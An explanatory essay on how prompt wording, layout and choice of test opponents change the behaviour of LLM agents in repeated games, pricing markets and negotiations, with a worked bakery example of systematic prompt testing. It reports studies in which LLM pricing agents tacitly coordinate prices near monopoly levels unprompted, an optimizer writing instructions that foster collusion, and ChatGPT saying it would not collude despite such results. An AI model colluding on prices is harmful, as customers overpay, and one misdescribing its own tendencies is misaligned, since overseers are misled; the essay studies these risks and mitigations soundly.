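| Persona written as | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | −75 | −78 | −36 | −1 |
| Table | −1 | −14 | −36 | −8 |

The three texts have nearly the same meaning. The prose version ends with an instruction to seek an advantage "while staying competitive". The list breaks the persona into four commands, the last of which is "Stay strategic and competitive". Because the list makes being competitive a separate command, a reader could reasonably take it as a slightly stronger push to compete.

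That difference can't explain what GPT-5.2 did. The table contains the same four commands as the list, with added labels such as "Goal" and "Style", and when given the table, the model cooperated with itself 97 percent of the time. Either the bullets mattered or the labels did, perhaps because "Style" makes competitiveness sound like a way of playing rather than an aim. Gemini's results are easier to explain as a response to the words, since the list and the table had the same effect on it.

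To see what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One copies the other player's last move, one chooses at random, one always cooperates and one always defects. They averaged the size of the wording's effect over the four programs and compared it with the effect between two copies:

*A* = *S*(copies) − *S*(programs),

where *S* is sensitivity, the absolute change in the cooperation rate. A positive *A* means that the effect was larger between copies, which they call amplification.

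| Model | Prose to list, against programs | Prose to list, between copies | Prose to table, against programs | Prose to table, between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.589 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | 0.074 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to the list gave *A* = 0.481, with a 95 percent interval from 0.327 to 0.622. For DeepSeek, the same switch had almost no effect when it played copies of itself, but some effect when it played the programs.

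The GPT-5.2 row shows the risk of testing an agent by itself. Someone who tried the three personas only against programs would conclude that the table changes the model's behavior more than the list does. But when copies of the model play each other, the list destroys cooperation and the table is harmless.

Amplification isn't the usual result, either. Ye and colleagues made 48 such comparisons, covering changes to the persona, the story and the way the prompt presents past rounds. Interaction made the effect detectably larger in 9 of them and smaller in 15, and made no detectable difference in 24. (They didn't correct these intervals for the number of comparisons, so a few of the 24 detectable differences may be due to chance.)

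Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also describe the opponent differently. In the games against programs, the prompt describes the opponent as following a fixed policy. In the games between copies, it describes the opponent as "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". A model that reads this may infer that its copy will make the same choice, so that both will get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, which makes cooperating better. It may reach that conclusion under one persona and not under another. The first round would help to separate the explanations, because a gap that appears before there is any history can't come from feedback. A cleaner experiment would describe the opponent in the same words throughout and reword the persona of only one copy.

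Ye and colleagues looked for similar effects in a larger group by simulating a social network of 100 agents. The agents had fixed opinions on regulating AI and could post, repost, reply or stay silent in each of 15 rounds. Each agent's profile was written as a list or as prose. GPT-5.2's agents took the same kind of action in 99.7 percent of matched decisions, but they picked the same person to respond to in only 55 percent. With prose profiles, they responded to people with other opinions more often, by 5 percentage points, and the network ended up less divided. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash did so less often with prose profiles, by 7 points. Some of the difference in whom agents answered would arise even if the profiles stayed the same, because one different post changes what nearby agents read next. Comparing two runs with identical profiles would show how much.

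### Two sellers and a demand formula

This kind of feedback could do the most harm to outsiders when models set prices, since customers pay those prices and never see a prompt. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI tools for pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods.

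After each period, an agent received the two prices and its own sales and profit. It had access to 100 periods of this history but not to the formula that determined sales, and it could communicate only through its price. A model retains nothing between calls, so each agent also wrote plans and insights, which the program copied into its next prompt.

Leaving out a factor that only changes the currency unit, the first firm's sales are

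*q*₁ = 100 · e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1).

We can think of 100 shoppers who each buy from one firm or neither. The 2 is the quality of each product, the 0.25 sets how reluctant shoppers are to switch over a small price difference, and the final 1 stands for those who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives the two prices that serve as benchmarks. Let *s* be the share of shoppers who buy from one firm. If that firm raises its price slightly, it earns more from each of those shoppers but loses some of them to its competitor or altogether. The gain and the loss balance when

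*p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − *s*).

If both firms price this way, each charges about 1.47 and sells to about 47 percent of shoppers. This price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and so the competitive price.

An owner of both firms wouldn't mind a shopper moving from one product to the other. Only the shoppers who buy nothing are a loss, and their share is 1 − 2*s*, so the condition becomes

*p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2*s*).

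At the joint-monopoly price of about 1.93, each firm sells to about 36 percent of shoppers and earns about 33.8 per period, compared with about 22.3 at the competitive price.

Two separate firms would both prefer the higher price, but each has a reason to undercut the other. If one stays at 1.93 and the other drops to 1.66, the cheaper firm earns about 41 and the other about 20. The market is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many possible prices instead of two actions, and the firms play it 300 times.

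### Two endings for one prompt

Both prompts told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit and that it should explore many pricing strategies. One (the profit prompt) ended by repeating the goal and telling the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The other (the undercutting prompt) ended by allowing risky or aggressive prices to gather data, reminding the agent that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and telling it to settle on a strategy only once it was confident. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars, or told the agent that its competitor was a program.

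Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged prices over the last 50 periods. The average price was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt, about 15 percent above the competitive level. Prices were clearly higher with the profit prompt, in some runs above the joint-monopoly price, and profits came close to the most the two firms could have earned together.

When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found a nearly optimal price in all three test runs. A merchant who tested it only this way would have had no warning of how it behaves against a competitor.

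The two endings differ in meaning, so the gap isn't purely an effect of wording. Fish and colleagues checked whether agents had learned something about demand from the undercutting prompt. When they asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials. The reminder therefore added no new information, though it may still have directed their attention. The permission to take risks and the advice not to settle early could also have lowered prices, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

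Their auction experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a single reminder. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Both prompts gave the same permission to take risks and the same advice about settling, but one added that lower bids mean lower payments and so more profit, while the other added that higher bids are more likely to win. Both reminders are true and fairly obvious. Over 12 runs with each prompt, bidders made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6 percent with the second.

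### Replacing an agent's plan

The agents' written plans suggest why the profit prompt led to higher prices. Agents with that prompt wrote more about keeping prices in a profitable range and avoiding price wars, while agents with the other prompt wrote more about undercutting and exploring. But a model's plan may not influence its choice.

Fish and colleagues tested this with a method they call implantation, which would be impossible with human managers. They took a finished run, went back to the start of an early period, and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence from another run. They also erased the agent's insights, which might have contradicted the new plan. Then they let the model choose its price again with the same market history.

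| Implanted plan | Number of tests | Average change in price | With the profit prompt | With the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | 3,024 | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | 4,032 | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The plans do affect prices. Erasing the insights can't explain the results, because both experiments erased them and prices moved in opposite directions. Each plan also had a larger effect on agents whose original prompt encouraged the opposite behavior, as we would expect if the profit prompt already made agents wary of price wars and the undercutting prompt already made them inclined to undercut.

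The effects are small, though. A change of 0.039 is about a twelfth of the distance between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, and the method measures only the next price, not where the market ends up. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences explicitly mentioned price wars. Reasoning about avoiding a price war is therefore one cause of the high prices, but probably not the main one in any single period.

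Feedback between the sellers could have amplified changes in their prices. With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 1 cent more when its competitor had charged 10 cents more in the previous period, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next period. If these averages described the agents completely, a lasting push on both sellers' prices would have about 25 percent more effect than the same push on one seller whose competitor's price was fixed. With the undercutting prompt, feedback would add only about 3 percent. But these estimates come from periods 101 to 300, when the agents had mostly finished searching for a price level. Feedback may have been stronger in the early periods.

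### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. A far more capable model than GPT-4 still priced well above the competitive level without being instructed to. Both sellers had the profit prompt in every run, so the experiment did not test the gap between the prompts.

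Garra reran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, and with 21 runs per prompt the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But prices were lower overall than in the original runs. They exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit prompt and in only 29 percent with the undercutting prompt, whose average price was slightly below that level. The gap between the two prompts has now appeared in two unrelated models, but the rerun did not reproduce the finding that both prompts raise prices above the competitive level.

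The sellers' reactions to each other also differed between the models. GPT-4 agents responded more strongly to the competitor's last price with the profit prompt, while DeepSeek agents did so with the undercutting prompt. The cause of the gap may differ from model to model.

### The competitor's prompt

A merchant writes only one of the prompts in a market, but the price its model sets can also depend on its competitors' prompts. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its competitor. It also charged less than it had when both sellers had the profit prompt.

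Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such differences between sellers more systematically in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using an open DeepSeek model in the same kind of market. Each prompt stated how much weight the agent should give future profits. A "patient" agent discounted them by 5 percent per period, and an "impatient" one ignored them. They ran each pairing ten times.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
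|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one running on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |

Changing an agent's patience or access to data changes its goals or information, not just the wording of its prompt. These differences matter to a prompt writer because they can't be seen in a competing agent. A patient agent that had charged 1.80 against another patient agent would settle at around 1.65 against an impatient one, and its owner, who had changed nothing, might look for a fault in the prompt.

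Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in ways like these, and that it weakens with four sellers and fails with five. The conclusion about the number of sellers is too strong. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the same formula gives about 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Their four patient agents charged 1.63 on average, which is 23 percent above the competitive price for four sellers rather than the reported 11 percent. The five agents never settled on a common price, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 1.51, about 15 percent above the competitive price for five.

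Competing sellers may also have the same prompt without their owners realizing it. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share ready-made instructions for ChatGPT, already offers several pricing assistants. Two competitors who pick the same assistant will have matching prompts even if they have never communicated.

### Markets of mixed models

Competitors may use different models as well as different prompts. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave every seller a shortened version of the profit prompt and varied the models instead. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods. Each seller used the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning set to its minimum. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times.

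The outcome is the share of a joint monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured. A share of 0 percent is the competitive result, and 100 percent is the most they could earn together. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Share of extra profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
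| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT's figure is negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the joint-monopoly level that shoppers stopped buying, which hurt both customers and sellers. A regulator who looked only at profits would mistake this market for a competitive one.

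Averaging the results of single-model markets doesn't predict the results of mixed ones. Gemini and DeepSeek together captured about as much as Gemini alone, and one seller of each kind captured almost nothing. Lee traces much of this to the opening prices. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models nearly stopped reacting, so a market that started high tended to stay high. Markets with no GPT seller settled on stable prices in 102 of 120 runs, but markets with at least one did so in only 11 of 100.

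The evidence on stability is strong, but the evidence on how mixing models changes profits is weaker. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, no pairing's profits differed significantly from the average of the corresponding single-model markets. Profits in the market with one seller of each kind differed significantly on one of two tests. Lee also used only small models and a single prompt, and a prompt that encouraged undercutting might well produce a different ranking.

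In the mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices up gained less from the higher prices than their rivals did. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, its sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. That six-cent difference left each Gemini seller behind by more than a quarter of the extra profit. The gap lasted because, after the opening phase, Gemini responded to an undercut by lowering its own price only 22 percent of the time.

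### Who is responsible for an innocuous prompt

Coordinated pricing generally violates competition law only if the sellers have agreed to it, as Lee notes. There is no agreement in these experiments, because the agents can't talk to each other and their owners ask only for profit, as any merchant would. Customers can still end up paying nearly the monopoly price because of a sentence in an agent's prompt instructing it not to undermine profitability.

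This can happen even when the merchant acts in good faith. Fish and colleagues describe a careful merchant who first asks the model whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had reached high prices in their experiment. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom they quote, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." By that standard, a firm is responsible for understanding its pricing agent, which it can't do by reading the prompt.

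A regulator who inspected prompts would face the same problem, since the profit prompt contains nothing that a rule could sensibly forbid. Requiring firms to add an instruction is easier, but the results vary. Fish and colleagues tried a version of the undercutting prompt that told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make a price cut more tempting. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original version, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues used a more exact instruction, to give future profit no weight, and prices did fall to the competitive level. But few firms would accept that instruction, because it would stop them from planning ahead.

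Garra compared a warning in the prompt with measures that change the market itself, using seven runs per prompt for each.

| Measure | Average price with the profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty that grows with persistent overpricing | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices near 1.47 | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

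(The third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, so the last row uses that figure.) With the warning, the gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant, but with seven runs per prompt, a remaining gap could easily fail to reach significance. The order of the measures is still plausible. Lee describes a related 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which agents chose quantities instead of prices. A prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

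Lee's results make it hard to decide which firm to penalize. A rule against leading prices up would punish the Gemini sellers, which gained less from the high price than their competitors. Penalizing the firm that gained most would instead punish a DeepSeek seller that had only priced a few cents below everyone else.

Any such rule also has to identify when a price is too high. The researchers could do this because they had written the demand formula and calculated 1.47 from it. In a real market nobody has the formula, and a merchant who sees steady prices and good profits has no obvious reason to suspect the prompt. Running the agent in a simulated market with known demand would reveal a tendency to overprice, but only against the competitors in the simulation.

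## Writing and testing an agent's instructions methodically

Whoever writes an agent's instructions has to choose the test opponents as carefully as the words. The table gives a procedure for doing both. Nobody seems to have compared the whole procedure with trial and error in a strategic task, so the only support for it is the evidence for its separate steps.

| Step | Reason | Sign that it has failed |
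|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the goal, the limits and the walk-away point | The agent can't weigh what nobody told it, and the tester needs a standard | Two people read a transcript and disagree about whether it went well |
| 2. State the payoffs, the number of rounds and what you know about the opponents | The agent fills gaps with guesses, which depend on the wording | The agent's reasoning relies on facts that aren't in the prompt |
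| 3. Build a fixed set of cases and opponents | Results are comparable only if every prompt faces the same situations | Every prompt does equally well against every opponent |
| 4. Draft several wordings | A single prompt can't show how much its wording matters | The drafts all express the same idea |
| 5. Choose the criterion | After seeing results, people tend to pick the measure that favors the draft they like | Someone wants a different measure once the results are in |
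| 6. Run every wording against every opponent, many times | One result may be luck | Answers are missing, or one move keeps recurring |
| 7. Test the winner on unseen cases | Its score partly reflects luck and the particular test cases | The score drops sharply |
| 8. Record the prompt, model version, settings and results | Otherwise nobody can repeat the test | Nobody can reproduce last month's result |
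| 9. Repeat after any change of model | A prompt's effect depends on the model | Live results drift although nobody edited the prompt |

### Saying what the agent should achieve

Suppose a bakery wants an agent to buy a pallet of flour each month by exchanging messages with a supplier (the example and its numbers are invented). The bakery's usual wholesaler always sells at $900, so $900 is the walk-away point, above which the agent should refuse to buy. The goal is to pay as far below $900 as possible. The flour has to arrive by Friday, and the agent must not invent competing offers. The bakery also tells the agent in the prompt that it may buy from the same supplier again and that nobody knows the supplier's lowest price.

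People can learn to write down requirements like these. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 novices either to practice stating requirements, with automated feedback on what was missing or unclear, or to take conventional training in prompt writing. Prompts improved by 20 percent in the first group and 1 percent in the second. An automatic prompt optimizer improved both groups' prompts but didn't close the gap. Prompts with better requirements also produced better output, and a newer model followed the stated requirements more closely, so stating them still mattered.

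The participants had to work out requirements that the researchers had already chosen, for example by looking at how a finished travel chatbot behaved. The bakery's owner has to decide what the requirements are, and the training may help less with that.

In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor that asks questions instead of suggesting fixes. It secretly runs the draft prompt to find what goes wrong, then asks, for example, what the program should do if a list is empty. Fifteen professional developers wrote three coding prompts, practiced with the tutor for an hour, and wrote three more without it. Their average score rose from 63 to 72 out of 100.

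Clarity scores stayed at 80, while scores for stating constraints rose from 51 to 66 and scores for saying what should happen when something goes wrong rose from 53 to 69. The developers already wrote clearly but left out limits and exceptions, and a negotiating agent's walk-away point is both a limit and an exception. The evidence is weak because the study had no control group and the second set of tasks differed from the first. The model behind the tutor also did the scoring, so participants may have learned to write what that model scores highly.

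### Choosing the opponents

The bakery's owner sets up four sellers. Each is a model with a fixed prompt, and a program enforces its price rules.

- The flexible seller starts high and comes down steadily, to $700 if necessary.
- The impatient seller asks $820, never moves, and leaves if it gets too many low offers.
- The matching seller asks $860 and lowers its price by as much as the agent raises its offer.
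- The expensive seller never goes below $950, so the right result is no deal.

In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale. They ran 13 agents through the same 1,800 price negotiations against simulated opponents with a hidden price limit, urgency and attitude. Of the six types of opponent, some revealed their attitude in their messages, some gave little away, and one put pressure on the agent. In some negotiations, no price suited both sides.

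Because Zhang and colleagues had programmed the opponents, they knew the best achievable result and could tell a bad agent from a difficult opponent. The strongest models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much they gained from them, a difference that counting deals alone would have missed. The researchers also included three simple programs that concede at a fixed rate. An agent that can't beat such a program isn't getting much from its instructions.

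A fully programmed seller that reads only the price will respond the same way to politeness and insults, so testing against it will underrate a friendly prompt. The bakery's sellers are language models for that reason.

Nobody can think of every case in advance, so the test set should grow. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* tested a tool for this with sixteen people. The tool suggests inputs the current prompt may handle badly and shows the model's answers. The user marks the bad ones and says why, then labels a few similar cases the tool generates. After revising the prompt, the user compares the old and new answers on all the cases collected so far. Participants built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions than with a simpler tool, and the model's behavior changed more consistently.

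Old test cases are worth keeping because a fix can break something else. Reiter's *Software engineering of prompts* describes adding a rule to stop one error and finding that the model then made new ones. If the bakery's agent buys stale flour at a very low price, the owner should add a seller with stale flour to the test set and rerun the other four cases.

When several people share an agent, test cases can also reveal that they want different things. If the bakery had two owners, a case in which a seller offers a discount in return for a small favor might reveal that only one of them wants to grant favors. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for online communities that design a chatbot together. The tool generates situations meant to expose gaps in the instructions or start an argument about what the bot should do. In an experiment, participants found that these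 cases revealed more possible improvements than standard generated cases and were more likely to bring out disagreements. Six communities on the chat service Discord then used the tool for five days to adapt bots to their own needs.

### Three wordings and four sellers

The owner writes three prompts with the same facts, goal and limits. They differ only in one paragraph about how to bargain.

- **Tough:** Negotiate hard. Start very low and don't give ground.
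- **Friendly:** Be warm and polite, and look for a deal that both sides are happy with.
- **Plan:** Open at $700. Raise your offer in small steps and ask for something in return each time. If the seller calls a price final and it is below $900, accept it.

Someone who tried each wording once against the flexible seller would probably pay about $720 with the tough wording, $750 with the plan and $790 with the friendly wording, so they would choose the tough one.

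The owner instead runs each wording 30 times against each seller, having decided beforehand to compare the wordings by average saving per negotiation, with all four sellers counting equally. A negotiation without a deal saves nothing, because the bakery then buys at $900 as usual. The table gives the average saving, with the number of deals out of 30 in brackets.

| Wording | Flexible seller | Impatient seller | Matching seller | Expensive seller | Average saving |
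|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | $180 (30) | $16 (6) | $34 (6) | $0 (0) | $57.50 |
| Friendly | $110 (30) | $80 (30) | $90 (30) | −$20 (12) | $65.00 |
| Plan | $150 (30) | $72 (27) | $120 (30) | $0 (0) | $85.50 |

The tough wording comes last. It gets the best price from the flexible seller but loses most of the deals with the impatient and matching sellers. If prices for the same wording and seller typically vary by about $25, the $7.50 difference between the tough and friendly wordings could be due to chance, but the plan's $20.50 lead over the friendly wording is far too large to be.

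Which wording is best depends on the measure. With the tough wording, the agent paid the least per completed deal, an average of $736, compared with $782 with the plan and $824 with the friendly wording, because it rarely reached a deal except with the seller who gives way. With the friendly wording, the agent completed the most deals, 102 out of 120, but 12 of those were purchases at $950 that it should have refused. An owner who chose the measure after seeing the results could justify any of the three.

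The weights also affect the result. If more than about 61 percent of real sellers are flexible and the other three types are equally common, the tough wording saves the most. The owner may not know the true shares, but a rough count from last year's purchases is better than leaving the weights to chance.

The software that places the order, rather than the prompt's wording, should enforce any rule the agent must never break. It could have prevented the 12 purchases above the limit by rejecting any price above $900.

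### Unseen cases and new models

The owner next tests the plan on sugar, which the wholesaler sells at $600 a pallet. The agent still opens at $700, as instructed, and pays more than $600 in 8 of 30 negotiations. The wording had produced the best results earlier partly because it included an opening price that suited flour.

The owner changes the instruction to "open about a fifth below the regular price", replaces "$900" with "the walk-away point", and tests the new prompt on all four flour sellers again. The sugar cases influenced the new wording and are no longer unseen, so the owner adds them to the regular set and uses butter for the final test. The prompt saves 8 percent of the regular price on butter, compared with 9.5 percent on flour, and a small drop like this is normal.

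Instructions need the same tests again when the model changes. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed instructions for GPT-4o-mini in several games and gave them unchanged to two other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved in all three games they tested. Grok 4 Fast's win rate rose 23 percentage points in one negotiation game but fell 6 to 8 points in two card games that it had already played well. Instructions developed for one model can therefore replace a better strategy that another model would have used without them.

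Reiter considers maintenance the most worrying part of working with prompts, because the supplier can update a model without warning or withdraw it. The bakery can rerun its regular set of tests each month and after any announced change.

### Recording what was varied

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, by Ye and colleagues, offers a checklist for such records called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It is meant for researchers who simulate societies, but it also suits a firm that tests an agent.

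TRAILS separates changes in how a prompt presents a situation from changes in the situation itself. The five kinds of change in presentation are layout, the order and priority of instructions, wording, how past events are shown, and the order of interactions. The eight kinds of change in the situation include the model, the agent's goals, the length of its memory and the rules of interaction. So far, the bakery has varied only the wording and the sellers. Since layout can matter too, the owner also tests the plan as a bulleted list.

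An audit card then connects the tests to a particular claim. The bakery's could look like this:

| Step on the card | The bakery's entry |
|---|---|
| State the claim | The plan saves more than the other two wordings |
| Sort the changes by whether they should matter | The type of seller should matter, but layout shouldn't |
| Fix the tests and the criterion in advance | Four sellers, 30 runs each, one model version; the plan must have the highest average saving |
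| Report the results | $85.50 against $65.00 and $57.50; the plan as a bulleted list saves $83 |
| Limit the claim | True if fewer than about 61 percent of sellers are flexible; untested with other models |

The card has four possible verdicts. A claim is robust if it holds under every change tested, and scope-limited if it holds only under some of the conditions that should matter, as the bakery's claim does. It is implementation-sensitive if an irrelevant change, such as a different layout, overturns it, and inconclusive if the tests are too few or too imprecise to decide.

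Ye and colleagues, who designed the card, audited the claim that copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate stably in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They judged the claim implementation-sensitive because the result depended on the persona's layout. Presenting past rounds differently changed cooperation by up to 6 percentage points, but they couldn't say whether that mattered because they hadn't fixed how large a change the claim could tolerate. They also couldn't judge whether their simulated social network formed an echo chamber, because they had set no threshold for one.

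Their work also shows why a record needs details. Their earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found that showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while how often agents were active made no significant difference. In the later paper, which also used GPT-5.2, activity mattered and the number of posts didn't. The two papers used different statistical tests, and other settings may have differed too. Without a full record, a reader can't tell what caused the reversal.

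### Letting a program write the prompt

A program can take over the drafting. Most automatic prompt optimizers work roughly like this:

1. The program runs a starting prompt on a set of training cases and scores each result.
2. It gives a second model, the optimizer, the current prompt and some of the results. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the optimizer sees ten examples, each with the input, the answer and its score.
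3. The optimizer writes a revised prompt.
4. The program scores the revision and decides which versions to keep.
5. It repeats the cycle until the budget runs out, and then somebody tests the winner on new cases.

Methods differ mainly in the fourth step. *GEPA* (2025) records the best score any version has reached on each training case and picks the next prompt to revise from the versions that hold those records. With one case per seller, it would keep all three of the bakery's wordings after the first round, because the tough one does best with the flexible seller, the friendly one with the impatient seller and the plan with the matching seller. The optimizer could then try to combine their strengths, whereas a search that kept only the wording with the best average score would have discarded two of them.

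The method needs a score that a program can calculate and enough cases to score. It didn't help when He, Naphade and Huang tried it with about eleven examples per person. Games suit this method because points and profits provide the score. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and Eimer (2026) raised success on a single-player puzzle from 0 to as much as 72.5 percent without retraining the model. Their system also split the work between two agents, so better wording may explain only part of the gain.

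Optimization can help in games with opponents too. In two negotiation games, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini won about 32 percent of the time with the default prompt, 37 to 51 percent with prompts from three existing optimizers, and 52 to 55 percent with their own method. The opponents were three models that the optimizers hadn't trained against. Their method also stores lessons from earlier games and adds some of them to the prompt, so it changes more than the wording.

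To allow for luck, the researchers ranked prompts by estimated skill minus a penalty for uncertainty, and ran 2,000 games per task. Even so, when they selected prompts by tournament results without keeping notes or replaying old situations, the win rate in one negotiation game fell from 32 to 25 percent.

### What an optimizer learns from its opponents

An optimizer can fit its prompt too closely to the training cases, as the bakery's owner did by writing "$700". In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a coding agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It added named lessons for individual tasks, some with details that seemed to come straight from the training cases, and these lessons made the agent worse at other tasks. In a game, the equivalent would be a prompt full of tricks for beating four particular sellers.

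Some designers try to prevent this through the optimizer's own instructions. In *NegotiationGym* (2025), a model acting as a negotiation coach adds one sentence of strategy after each practice negotiation and is forbidden to mention specific prices, names or budgets. This restriction would have excluded the $700, but not a general rule such as "always wait for the seller to move first" that works only because the training sellers happen to be patient.

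In Xie and colleagues' two negotiation games, lessons learned in one raised the win rate in the other by 5.6 points, but lessons transferred in the opposite direction made no difference. Because it is hard to predict what will carry over, a prompt that does well in one kind of negotiation needs to be tested again in the next.

Optimizing the prompt of AI sellers in a market may also lead them to collude. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had two GPT-5.2 sellers compete in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. An optimizer read the complete records and revised the instructions both sellers shared. After three rounds of revision, the sellers' prices were steadier and their profits were closer to what each would earn under a joint monopoly. The pattern also appeared in four new markets.

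The second version of the instructions advised sellers to "ratchet" their prices upward when competitors' prices rose, and the third told them to avoid ties and avoid being the most expensive. No one had asked for collusion, and a manager could approve each instruction as ordinary business advice.

The evidence is only suggestive. Total profit didn't change significantly, and the sellers already charged more than the competitive price before the optimization. The improvement in coordination had a *p*-value of 0.03, apparently without a correction for testing several rounds and measures. The optimization also targeted the two sellers' combined profit, which directly rewarded coordination. A merchant who optimized a prompt for their own profit, against competitors that sometimes cut prices, might get a different result.

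That suggests that such a test should score only the principal's own profit and include some competitors that undercut on price. The tester can compare the final prices with the competitive price, which is known in a simulation. The tester should also read the winning prompt before using it.

Adding a prohibition is worth trying but needs testing too. When Keppo and colleagues told pricing agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, average prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05 in most conditions, far below the competitive price of 1.47 and barely above the cost of 1. When the agents had less data, however, the price was 1.44. A firm won't keep an instruction for long if it nearly eliminates profit, so the prohibition needs to be tested in several wordings, like the rest of the prompt.

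### How much testing is worth doing

Many practitioners skip most of these steps. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* reports interviews with five people who build applications on language models, and sums up the problem as "prompting is fast, but evaluation is slow". One of the five spent two months only adjusting prompts, then had to settle for the result. Test sets were often informal lists, though some teams sorted cases by difficulty or tested harmful requests carefully because a failure would have serious consequences. Reiter notes that many people without programming skills are happy with limited testing because they would otherwise have no system at all.

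In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues answer the objection that full audits require too many resources by matching the amount of testing to the claim. Exploring an idea takes only a few checks, and a simulation that will guide policy needs the most. They suggest varying what is most likely to affect the claim, trying a wide range of versions instead of two similar ones, and testing several models before making a claim about models in general. They also ask researchers to say what they left untested.

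Comparing the three wordings for the bakery takes 360 negotiations, which costs $18 at five cents each. Setting up the sellers and reading a sample of the transcripts might also take the owner a day. The plan saves $28 more per negotiation than the tough wording, or $336 a year for twelve pallets. One bakery would roughly break even, while a chain of fifty would gain $16,800 a year.

A much smaller test would catch the worst mistake. If the owner runs the tough wording once against each of the four sellers, there is a 96 percent chance that the agent will lose at least one of the two deals with the impatient and matching sellers. Four runs against the flexible seller would reveal nothing, so someone who can do only a few runs should use them on different opponents. A small test is more likely to miss occasional failures. A single run with the expensive seller has only a 40 percent chance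 of showing that the agent overpays with the friendly wording, and three runs have a 78 percent chance.

A light test is enough when a person approves each deal, the sums are small and a bad result is easy to reverse. An agent needs more testing if it acts unattended many times a day or faces opponents with a reason to look for its weaknesses. The amount of testing should also depend on what people other than the principal stand to lose. For example, a merchant may lose nothing from a pricing agent that keeps prices too high, while its customers overpay.
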